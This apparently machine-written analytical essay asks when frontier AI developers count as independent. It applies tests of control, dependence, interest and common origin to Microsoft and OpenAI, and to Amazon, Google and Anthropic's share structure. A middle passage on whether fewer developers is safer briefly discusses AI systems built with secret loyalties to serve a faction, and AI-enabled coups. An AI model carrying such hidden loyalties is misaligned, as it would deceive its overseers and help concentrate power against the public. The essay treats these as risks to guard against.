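# When two frontier AI developers count as independent

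## What counting frontier developers is for, and what could make two of them one

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best available capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American examples, and Chinese companies such as Z.ai follow some months behind. People who ask how concentrated advanced AI has become often begin by counting these developers. This is hard because some developers hold shares in others, rent data centres from them, raise money from the same investors, train models on a competitor's outputs or answer to the same government. Anyone counting them must first settle when two developers are independent, meaning that each can decide and act differently from the other.

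People who agree on every fact about Google and Anthropic can still disagree about whether the companies count as two developers, because they want the count for different purposes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reported that Google held 13.4% of the company, all in non-voting shares. Google also rented chips to Anthropic, resold Claude to its own cloud customers for a fee, and sold its Gemini models to many of the same businesses. One person could count two developers because Google's shares carry no votes. Another could count one and a fraction because Google profits when Anthropic does well and supplies chips that Anthropic needs.

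### What the number is for

The number of independent developers matters mostly because it affects whether a bad decision can be reversed. If one of several developers makes a bad decision, another can refuse to do the same, correct the mistake, or win the customers who dislike it. With a single developer, correction has to come from inside the organisation or from the state.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines this contrast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Forethought grants that a single project could adopt internal checks and let outside companies sell access to its models. But the project's leaders could drop those policies more easily than a company can ignore a competitor.

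Reversibility takes in several different hopes, though, and two developers can be separate enough for one of them and not for another.

Competition between two developers benefits customers when each earns more by winning business from the other. A firm that owns a tenth of its rival has a slightly weaker motive to compete, because it recovers ten cents, through its shares, of every dollar of profit it loses to the rival. It still loses the other ninety cents, which is a good reason to compete, but its motive would be much weaker if it owned half of the rival.

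Developers are independent for the purpose of refusing an order only if nobody can command them all at once. The order might come from an official, or a developer's own chief executive, who wants an AI system that secretly serves one faction. Davidson (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, so that a small group cannot use it to seize power. That advice would not help if one government could direct all the providers, so even fierce commercial rivals could count as one developer for this purpose. Refusal by developers may also come to matter more. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order. It expresses doubt that companies can fill the gap, partly because government contracts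 often forbid them to keep any data, so they can see little of what their models are doing.

A hospital network that keeps two AI suppliers wants the second to be running if the first goes bankrupt, loses a court case or suffers a cyberattack. Shared data centres, chips and lenders matter a great deal for this purpose, and ownership hardly matters. If three suppliers each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, from unrelated causes, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. If that 10% risk instead comes entirely from a cloud company they all rent from, whose failure would take down all three, the chance is 10%.

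Counting developers also matters when someone wants a second opinion. A company may use one model to check code that another wrote, or ask both the same question about a drug's side effects. The second opinion is worth little if the models' errors are correlated, meaning that they make the same mistakes on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. This can happen even when the developers have different owners, cloud providers and governments, if one trained its model on the other's outputs.

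### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Many people who worry about advanced AI make a serious case that fewer frontier developers would be better, although the discussion so far could suggest that a higher count is always better.

When there are several developers, each has a reason to race the others and may skimp on safety work to save time. Forethought expects racing to do the most harm between human-level and superintelligent AI, when a pause would be most valuable and a developer with rivals close behind would be least able to pause. Having several developers also makes theft easier, because each holds its own model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and a thief needs to break into only one of them. A single project would have more money for defence and probably the help of government security agencies. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided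 essay against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

Some proposals would leave only one frontier developer. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that most of the gains would come from an international project with a legal or practical monopoly on building AGI, provided that the arrangement also keeps the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives the possibility that AGI leads to a world government as a reason to prefer that a coalition of democracies, rather than a private company, run the first AGI project on interim terms.

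Another argument, from probability, borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn that contains a few ruinous ones. Every developer that builds a very capable system makes another draw. If each draw carries an independent 5% chance of disaster, the risk is 5% with one developer and 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, with five.

The sum is right, and it follows from the same independence as the hospital's. Independence makes it less likely that every developer will fail, but more likely that at least one will. Which of these should worry people depends on the harm they have in mind. If one developer's failed system can cause disaster whatever the others do, each extra developer adds risk. If the others can contain the failure, or if the danger is that somebody uses the only available system for private ends, extra developers are protection. The sum also holds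 the 5% fixed, but the number of developers would probably change it, because racing raises it and scrutiny by competitors lowers it.

The case for several developers rests mainly on the second kind of danger. Forethought argues that competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, and that a lone project would face few outsiders with either. It could more easily build secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve a particular person) into an AI system without anyone noticing. It would have no commercial reason to sell its best systems to the rest of the world, so it could keep them for itself. It would also be closer to the US government, whose attention several projects would have to share. The forum summary of *AI-enabled coups* likewise describes the risk of a coup as especially significant if a single project has much more powerful systems than anyone else. *Multipolar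 AI is Underrated* adds some slower dangers, such as one organisation's values becoming permanent, or ruthless people winning control of the only organisation that matters.

Forethought also doubts that centralising would improve safety as much as its supporters expect. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several projects without merging them. Rivals sometimes compete to look responsible, for instance by publishing safety research. Pooling all western computing power might lengthen the American lead over China, leaving room for a pause, or it might prompt China to pool its own and try harder to steal the results. A large enough single project could be harder to secure because it would have so many staff and buildings to infiltrate.

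Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development in one project is probably bad on balance because it concentrates power. But it calls the paper a rough research note and the overall question very unclear, and it says it could be wrong if, for example, nobody can secure several projects well enough. That level of confidence seems about right, because the arguments are about mechanisms and nobody has been able to observe both arrangements. Forethought also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between having one project and having several.

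The debate mostly assumes that several projects are several independent actors. Ties between developers can reduce the benefits of having many of them while leaving most of the costs. Two developers that rent from the same cloud company still race each other, and a thief still has two sets of weights to try to steal, but a single outage can stop both. Two developers under the same government's orders still compete for customers, but neither refuses those orders. An industry of five nominally separate developers could therefore have most of the racing expected from five independent ones but much less of the protection.

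### Four tests

Each of the purposes above fails through a different sort of tie, and four tests pick those ties out.

1. Control: who can command? Two developers count as one if either can decide the other's policy, or if some third party can decide both.
2. Dependence: who can cut off? A developer is less separate from whoever could deprive it of something it cannot quickly replace, such as money, access to customers or compute (the specialised chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models).
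3. Interest: who gains from whose success? Shares count here whether or not they carry votes.
4. Common origin: whose models share flaws? Training on the same data, or on another model's outputs, can give two models the same blind spots.

The tests of control and dependence also cover governments. A state that can order a developer to act has a form of control over it, and a developer depends on a state that can take away its licence, contracts or supply of chips.

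For second opinions, almost the only tie between developers that matters is common origin, and for survival it is dependence. For competition, shared interests matter, and so does control, because a parent company can tell its subsidiary to stop competing. Refusal is the most demanding purpose, because a developer with its own board and voters may still give in to a supplier that threatens to switch off its machines.

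Ties between developers often run through a third party, so two developers that have no dealings with each other can still share an investor, a landlord or a regulator. Ties are also often one-sided. A cloud company may be able to stop a developer's work within a day, while the developer can only deprive the cloud company of revenue. That revenue still gives the developer some protection, because a supplier that earns billions from a customer has a reason not to carry out its threats. It is much harder for outsiders to establish whether a supplier would cut off a customer than whether it could.

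By these tests Google and Anthropic are two developers for control, and somewhat less than two for dependence and for interest.

### The legal ladder of control

Of the four, control has the most developed law. UK merger law recognises three levels of control, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explains in its December 2025 guidance on merger jurisdiction. When one business gains even the lowest level of control over another, the two legally "cease to be distinct", and the CMA may review the deal if it is also large enough.

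The lowest level is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy without deciding it. Policy here means matters such as the budget, the business plan, senior appointments and major investments, not day-to-day management. The CMA does not have to show that an investor has used this influence, only that it could. The next level is de facto control, where the investor decides policy in practice without holding a majority of the votes. Legal control, which the guidance calls a controlling interest, generally means more than 50% of the votes.

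An imaginary investor buying into a British AI company could climb like this:

- With 10% of the votes and no other ties, the investor is almost certainly not on the ladder. The CMA has only rarely found material influence below 15%.
- At 20% the shares alone would probably not be enough. A seat on the board could tip the balance. So could a contract that makes the company buy most of its compute from the investor, if it could not readily buy elsewhere and the investor could threaten to withdraw the supply over a policy it disliked.
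- Just above 25% the investor can normally block special resolutions, the shareholder votes that certain major decisions require. That is likely to count as material influence even if one other person owns all the remaining shares.
- At 40%, if shareholders with only 70% of the votes ever turn up, the investor casts 57% of the votes at the meeting and probably has de facto control.
- Above 50% the investor has legal control. Somebody else with a large minority holding may have material influence at the same time.

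The CMA can review each step up to a higher level of control as a new merger. The levels are less distinct than the percentages suggest, and the CMA acknowledges that no "bright line" divides the factors behind material influence from those behind de facto control. According to *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie, the UK government has proposed replacing the open-ended assessment of material influence, the lowest level, with a closed list of criteria.

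The EU requires more than material influence for control. Its Merger Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2004) defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a business through rights, contracts or any other means. Global Legal Post's *European Union* explains this as the ability to impose or block strategic decisions, which a minority shareholder with a veto over the budget can have.

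EU law also decides whether two companies are one for a particular purpose. It uses the concept of a single economic entity, or "economic unit", to decide who must answer for a cartel. Cauffman (2022), in *Case C-882/19 Sumal SL v. Mercedes Benz Trucks España SL*, explains that a parent and a subsidiary form one when the subsidiary carries out the parent's instructions instead of deciding for itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) made the concept functional, so a court has to identify the unit by the subject matter of the agreement in dispute. A truck-buyer who wanted compensation from a subsidiary for its parent's cartel therefore had to show, in principle, that the cartel covered the same products that the subsidiary sold.

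The ladder covers only part of what the four tests cover. Dependence on a supplier counts only when the supplier can use it to influence the company's strategic decisions, so a developer may not be on the ladder even if a supplier with no say over its plans could take away its data centres tomorrow. A shareholder with only the ordinary rights that protect an investment is also unlikely to have material influence, however large the profits. The ladder does not cover shared flaws in models.

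Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, thinks these gaps have had consequences. From late 2023, competition authorities in four jurisdictions reviewed eight deals between AI companies and large technology firms, and placed nearly all of them outside merger law. Meanwhile, influence over the leading developers accumulated through part-ownership, compute contracts and access close to the boardroom. Vaithyanathan concedes that a standard broad enough to catch all this would also catch ordinary investment. That is a problem for a regulator, which would have to investigate every deal the standard caught. Someone who only wants to count separate actors can use a broader standard, and can record a tie without deciding whether it is unlawful.

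### Where the frontier stops

A count also needs a list of candidates, and that list depends on the measure used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, offers several measures on its data page *Leading AI companies*. One dataset estimates how much computing power five leading developers use. A separate study covers China's six leading AI firms, which look marginal by revenue because together they earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

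They look much closer on capability. In October 2026 Epoch AI ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its index of cyber skills. GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On that measure, Z.ai would qualify under a rule that includes developers within one year of the leader, but not under a three-month rule.

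Whether a developer belongs at the frontier depends on how its models compare with the best ones, not on whether it is independent. A wholly independent company can be far behind, and a company under the leader's control can have models as good as the leader's. The two questions are easy to confuse because both affect the final count. The list of candidates therefore has to stay fixed while the tests of independence vary. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the count fell because two developers had become one or because a third had fallen behind.

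Where to draw the line still depends partly on the purpose of the count. A model six months behind may be good enough to check a stronger model's arithmetic or keep a hospital's records system running. It would be less useful to a government that needed someone able to match or expose what the leading developer had just built.

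## Microsoft and OpenAI: a large stake and years of exclusive cloud supply

Almost any list of frontier developers would include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its independence from Microsoft is harder to judge, because Microsoft has been its largest investor, its only cloud supplier, a reseller of its models and a competitor for its customers. The answer also keeps changing, since the two companies have signed or rewritten their terms six times since 2019. A count of independent developers based on the 2023 contracts would be wrong by now.

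### From one cloud to several

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, four months after OpenAI's non-profit set up a for-profit subsidiary. It added about $2 billion in March 2021 (an amount inferred from the total) and $10 billion in January 2023. The fullest public account of what Microsoft received in return is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision on whether the partnership amounted to a merger.

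Microsoft's investment gave it very few voting rights, and these were mostly the usual protections of a financial investor. The non-profit kept control of OpenAI's management through a wholly owned company. Microsoft's profits from the investment were capped at a multiple of the amount it invested, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements removed that right.

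Microsoft did get exclusivity. OpenAI had to buy supercomputers that Microsoft built for it, rent the rest of its compute from Microsoft, and host all its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft also received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), so that only the two companies could exploit it. The licence excluded some IP, including anything relating to AGI. Under the 2019 agreements, Microsoft alone was responsible for turning the partnership's new technology into products, but OpenAI gained some right to do so in 2021. OpenAI still decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

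OpenAI's need for compute grew quickly, and in January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal, which meant that OpenAI had to offer it each new contract before going elsewhere. Microsoft kept its exclusivity over the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, but let OpenAI build capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training. That permission allowed for Stargate, a new company that OpenAI announced the same day. Stargate planned to begin by investing $100 billion in American AI infrastructure for OpenAI, with money from SoftBank, Oracle, the investment firm MGX and OpenAI itself.

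OpenAI then added more cloud suppliers. According to Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, it agreed in the summer of 2025 to run its services on Google's cloud. That October, the two companies renegotiated again to let OpenAI become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which it did the same month. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Azure. Microsoft was to keep exclusive access to OpenAI's models until the two companies judged that OpenAI had reached AGI.

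After the restructuring, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new company, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) valued at $135 billion. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26%, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). Despite its slightly smaller stake, the Foundation, not Microsoft, appoints the board.

In a February 2026 deal with Amazon, OpenAI said it planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. It also made Amazon's cloud the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents. As part of the deal, Amazon planned to become a large shareholder in OpenAI. According to Foley, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action.

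Two months later it agreed to terms that permitted the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same list on 27 April:

- OpenAI can serve all its products to customers on any cloud. They still appear first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others as well.
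- OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, at the same percentage as before, up to a total cap.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so the companies have much less reason to argue over whether a future model is AGI.

The ownership has changed little since. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, gives the stake as still 27% in its summary of Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, when CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put its value at $852 billion. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI had not decided when to go ahead. A public version of the filing would have to describe OpenAI's main contracts and its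 shareholders' rights, and could settle several questions that the companies have not yet answered publicly.

Google and Amazon, which now also supply OpenAI, each own part of Anthropic. Using several clouds makes it much harder for any one company to shut OpenAI down. But OpenAI now rents from the same companies as Anthropic, its closest competitor, so a failure at one of them is more likely to hurt both developers.

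### What the UK authority found

The CMA began investigating on 8 December 2023 and concluded on 5 March 2025 that it had no jurisdiction to review the partnership. The full text of the decision gives much less support for treating Microsoft and OpenAI as separate than this outcome might suggest.

The CMA found that Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, which can be enough for a merger review. But the CMA has only a few months to act on a merger, and it had not thought the 2019 investment worth investigating, because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a note about the new agreement. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft probably had material influence already and the new agreement had not changed this. By 2025 it could therefore intervene only if Microsoft had since gone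 from influencing OpenAI's policy to deciding it.

The companies disagreed about how much power Microsoft had over OpenAI. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019 but denied having more. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024, it told the CMA that Microsoft had levers over five critical inputs, and it later gave examples of Microsoft using them. The CMA redacted the five inputs from its published decision. OpenAI may have become more candid, but it was also preparing to restructure, which meant bargaining with Microsoft, and a regulator's attention could have helped it do so.

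The CMA looked for influence in three places: Microsoft's investment and role in governance, its supply of compute, and its rights over OpenAI's IP.

On governance, Microsoft had more influence in practice than its contracts suggest. Internal documents show that the two companies' senior managers were in regular contact, and that Microsoft on occasion used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. OpenAI complained that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its ordinary investor protections as leverage over the planned restructuring, and the CMA thought that the way Microsoft might have used this right was consistent with a high degree of influence.

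Other evidence favored treating OpenAI as independent of Microsoft. Microsoft obtained the right to send a non-voting observer to the non-profit's board in December 2023 and gave it up the following July. The board grew to ten members by January 2025, most of them independent. OpenAI also became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, though Microsoft took part in that round as well.

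The evidence on compute was stronger. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI by supplying its compute, and that this pressure might affect OpenAI's incentives to act independently. Microsoft's conduct had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, though the published text omits what Microsoft did.

Microsoft's IP rights gave it a say over some of OpenAI's commercial partnerships. In early 2023, for example, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, for reasons the CMA does not publish, and the other company apparently built its own product through OpenAI's API instead.

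Microsoft offered OpenAI's later deal with Apple as proof that OpenAI acted independently. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft seems to have been content with the deal, and a company controlled by its investor could still do things the investor doesn't mind. Stronger evidence is that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a product aimed at Microsoft's business customers, in August 2023 and later connected ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as Microsoft's OneDrive.

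Overall, the CMA found a "high level of material influence" but no de facto control. Microsoft could press OpenAI, delay it and perhaps sometimes block it, but OpenAI had found new investors, arranged compute from others and pursued customers in ways that did not suit Microsoft. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut?*, a law firm's commentary on the case, concludes that concrete examples of a company acting against its investor's interests will be important evidence in similar cases.

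The CMA said it relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute. It did not fully explain why these mattered so much, but the legal test suggests a reason. De facto control requires the ability to decide a company's policy, which takes more than vetoes, and most of Microsoft's investor and IP rights were vetoes. A sole supplier of compute can do more, because its choices about how much to deliver and when can largely determine how big a model its customer trains and how many users the customer can serve. Compute was therefore the most likely route to de facto control, and the January 2025 terms narrowed it.

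The CMA also applied the test to the relationship as it stood at the time of the decision. It gave full weight to terms that Microsoft had announced six weeks earlier, and treated the preceding years of exclusive supply mainly as evidence of how Microsoft behaved when it had the opportunity to influence OpenAI. The CMA never said what it would have decided on the 2024 terms. Even under the new terms, it thought that Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence. Macfarlanes suggests that the companies may have changed some of their arrangements in response to the investigation, which would mean that the investigation helped make OpenAI more independent.

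Two other authorities declined to treat the partnership as a reviewable merger. Germany's Bundeskartellamt decided in November 2023 that OpenAI had done too little business in Germany when Microsoft first gained influence over it. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, which EU law requires for a merger review.

### November 2023 as a test

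The event that prompted the UK investigation is the closest thing to a test of OpenAI's independence. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, without consulting Microsoft, which heard less than an hour before the public did. On the evening of 19 November Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to run a new research lab. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. On the morning of 21 November Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any of them who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI's management announced that Altman would return and that two of the three directors who did not work for the company, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, would leave the board.

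Anyone who judges independence by formal control can take the board's removal of OpenAI's chief executive as strong evidence that OpenAI was independent. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company but had no nominees on the board and no way to stop the removal, and the board's reasons had nothing to do with Microsoft.

The board's decision to remove Altman lasted only four days, which could suggest that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI. The CMA took a middle view, calling Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but OpenAI's own people organised the petition, and Altman and the executives handled most of the discussions with the board. Microsoft had hardly any direct contact with the directors. It gave its views on the new board only through Altman, and those views were not decisive.

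The dependence test explains why the job offer was so powerful, which both of these readings leave out. Any rich company could have offered OpenAI's researchers a salary, but Microsoft already had a licence to most of OpenAI's technology and owned the computers it ran on, so it could offer them something close to the work they were already doing. Microsoft did not need to threaten to switch anything off. The board had full legal authority over OpenAI, but if the researchers had left, it might have had very little to control.

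Microsoft's financial interest seems to have favored keeping OpenAI separate. Microsoft had a chance to hire most of OpenAI's staff without buying the company, but it supported Altman's efforts to return instead. It may have thought its investment was worth more with OpenAI intact, or it may have wanted to avoid regulatory attention.

The episode is a poor test of whether OpenAI can defy Microsoft, because Altman, the staff and Microsoft all wanted the same thing, so nobody can separate Microsoft's influence from theirs. Cases where OpenAI's management and Microsoft had different interests are more useful. In early 2023, OpenAI's proposed work with a competitor of Microsoft came to nothing. In February 2026, OpenAI signed with Amazon despite Microsoft's complaints, and Microsoft then changed its contract with OpenAI to allow the deal. These are only two cases, and the reason for the first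 outcome is secret, but they are consistent with Microsoft's hold weakening as OpenAI found other suppliers.

The episode should also worry anyone who relies on a developer's board to refuse an unlawful order or stop a dangerous project. The directors had all the formal powers they needed, but they could not enforce their decision when their staff and main supplier opposed it. The staff's success is some comfort, since they might also resist a bad order, but they would find that harder if the supplier opposed them.

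### What Microsoft would lose

By 2026, Microsoft depended a good deal on OpenAI too. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* reported that Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June. That was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue, which was $241.8 billion in the first three quarters, according to its accounts, and $90.0 billion in the last (Microsoft, 2026).

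OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue is rising fast. OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of that revenue, or about 11%, in the three months to September 2026, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox in the same quarter. As recently as March, Microsoft could state that no single customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue.

OpenAI makes up a much larger part of Microsoft's AI business. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI sales in the year to June, according to the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. Microsoft does not publish a directly comparable total, so Bloomberg estimated one of about $34 billion by assuming that the 123% growth rate Microsoft reported for March had continued. If that assumption is somewhat off, OpenAI's share would differ from 70% but would probably still be more than half.

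OpenAI's payments to Microsoft cover computing power and model development as well as the revenue share, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent*. The revenue share seems to be the smaller part. KnowTechie reported on leaked documents that put it at $865.8 million for the first nine months of 2025. That is supposedly 20% of OpenAI's revenue, but neither company has confirmed the percentage.

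OpenAI has also promised Microsoft money that it has not yet paid. At the end of 2025 Microsoft had a backlog of $625 billion in cloud orders, and Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $280 billion. Some investors worried that OpenAI might not become profitable. According to CentrumXP, by the end of June 2026 OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion in unpaid bills, about three months' worth at that year's average rate.

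These sums protect OpenAI to some extent. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, Microsoft would lose a tenth of its revenue and a very large part of its order book, and its stake in OpenAI would lose value. The protection is weaker while chips are scarce, because Microsoft could probably rent many of the same machines to somebody else within months, and OpenAI might not be able to replace them as quickly. OpenAI also cannot easily threaten to take its business elsewhere, because it has already committed to the $250 billion.

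Microsoft also needs OpenAI's models, which run inside its Copilot assistants and other products. Its licence protects its access to them until 2032, however the companies' relationship changes. If a hospital uses an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft could therefore probably keep the model running even if OpenAI went bankrupt.

The licence might let Microsoft supply an OpenAI model to a government for a purpose that OpenAI had refused to serve. The CMA mentions restrictions on how the companies may use OpenAI's IP but publishes few of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would prevent this. If they would not, OpenAI's refusal would have much less effect than its legal independence suggests.

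### Whether Microsoft's own models make it a frontier developer

Treating Microsoft and OpenAI as one actor reduces the number of independent frontier developers by one, but only if Microsoft is itself a frontier developer. Otherwise the number stays the same, because OpenAI was the only one of the two being counted.

Microsoft has been building its own models, called MAI, and some coverage already ranks them among the top models. Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, wrote that the revised agreement left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. A month later, Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported that Microsoft was using MAI models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's for some app features.

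Microsoft has described mostly narrow uses for its MAI models. In the spring of 2026 it told investors that MAI models were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint, and that it was working towards using another to transcribe speech in Copilot and Teams. A company can be very good at transcription without coming close to the frontier in general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that, on the day Microsoft disclosed its income from OpenAI, a Microsoft executive told staff to default to OpenAI's model for their internal work. Microsoft would have less reason to do that if it had an equally good general-purpose model of its own, although cost and contracts could also explain the instruction.

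So as of mid-2026, Microsoft does not look like a separate frontier developer. It could become one quickly, since it has the money, the data centres and its own chip, Maia 200, which Microsoft says now runs both OpenAI and MAI models. It also has a growing motive to become one. The Decoder connects Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI's money with its recent enthusiasm for open-weight models and its warnings about a few proprietary models capturing the value of whole industries.

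If Microsoft does reach the frontier, a model it developed from OpenAI's would probably be a worse check on OpenAI's work than one it trained from scratch on its own data. Microsoft told the same investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP", which it has paid to license, to improve its products and reduce their cost.

### Verdict before and after April 2026

| Test | Before April 2026 | After April 2026 |
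|---|---|---|
| Control | Two actors, with Microsoft strongly influencing OpenAI | Two actors, with less influence |
| Dependence | Close to one until January 2025, then loosening | Two actors that still need each other badly |
| Interest | Partly joined, with each earning from the other's sales | Partly joined, but only on Microsoft's side |
| Common origin | Nearly one, because Microsoft's main AI products used OpenAI's models | Still mostly one, with some features on Microsoft's own models |

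Of the four verdicts, the one on control is the least likely to be wrong. No authority has found that Microsoft could decide OpenAI's policy, and Microsoft has since lost the exclusive rights that gave it much of its influence. But it keeps a 27% stake, and someone applying the UK guidance today could well still find that it has material influence over OpenAI.

The April 2026 amendment reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft less than it might seem. OpenAI had been free to train its models elsewhere since January 2025, and Microsoft had lost its right of first refusal that October. By spring 2026 OpenAI already had agreements with Google and Amazon, and Foley thinks the amendment mostly gave Microsoft's formal approval to what was already happening. Its main new effect was to let OpenAI sell all its products through other clouds, so Microsoft no longer stood between OpenAI and those clouds'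 customers.

The April terms changed the test of interest more. If a business cancels a $100 subscription to Microsoft's Copilot and spends the money on ChatGPT, Microsoft gets $20 back through the revenue share, assuming the leaked percentage is right. Microsoft also earns money if ChatGPT serves that customer from an Azure data centre, and its shares give it a 27% interest in any remaining profit. OpenAI no longer receives a share of Microsoft's revenue when a customer moves the other way. OpenAI therefore has a stronger incentive to take customers from Microsoft than Microsoft has to take them from OpenAI.

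The revenue share is capped, so once Microsoft is confident of collecting the full amount by 2030, an extra sale by OpenAI brings the payments forward but does not increase the total. Microsoft's motive to compete then recovers a little. How soon this happens depends on the size of the cap, which the companies have not published.

The result of the common-origin test has changed least, because it depends on which models Microsoft puts in its products, and the contract does not oblige Microsoft to change them. Someone who asks Copilot to check an answer from ChatGPT may be using the same model twice, even though the products come from different companies. This is less likely than in 2023 because Microsoft also uses Anthropic's models and its own, but the customer would need to find out which model was answering to rule it out.

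## Amazon, Google and Anthropic: non-voting stakes held by suppliers and rivals

Anthropic has two main partners of similar size, whereas OpenAI began with one dominant partner. Amazon and Google each own more than a tenth of Anthropic, rent computing power to it, sell Claude to their own cloud customers and make models that compete with Claude. Google's Gemini models belong on any list of frontier models, so treating Google and Anthropic as one actor would lower the count of frontier developers. Amazon's Nova models may not belong on that list, but Amazon still affects whether Anthropic can act on its own decisions. Anthropic had to describe all these ties in the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering, so the case is unusually well documented.

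### Who has the votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of that prospectus, defines five classes of shares:

- Class A shares are the ones the public can buy. Each has one vote, but together they have only 49.9% of the general shareholder vote, however many exist.
- Class N shares earn the same profits as Class A but have no vote, except where the law requires one. They belong mainly to "strategic business partners", including Amazon and Google.
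- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. It belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders.
- Class T is a single share belonging to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It earns nothing, but the trustees use it to elect a majority of the board.
- Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders. They earn nothing and vote only on certain limited matters.

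The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can choose all three. The Trust elects the other four, one of whom needs an additional approval, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and appoint their successors by majority vote. Four of the five trustee seats were filled at the time of the offering.

This arrangement gives Amazon and Google no part in ordinary decisions. If Google wanted to buy all of Anthropic, Delaware law would normally require approval first from the board, where the Trust's directors have a majority, and then from the shareholders, where the founders have a majority of the votes. Class N holders would generally get a vote only if Anthropic tried to change its charter in a way that harmed their class in particular.

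The founders could lose their voting majority. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among Class A votes. The public's shares could decide some questions, and would matter much more after the founders left. Amazon and Google would still have no votes, but their Class N shares would become voting Class A shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

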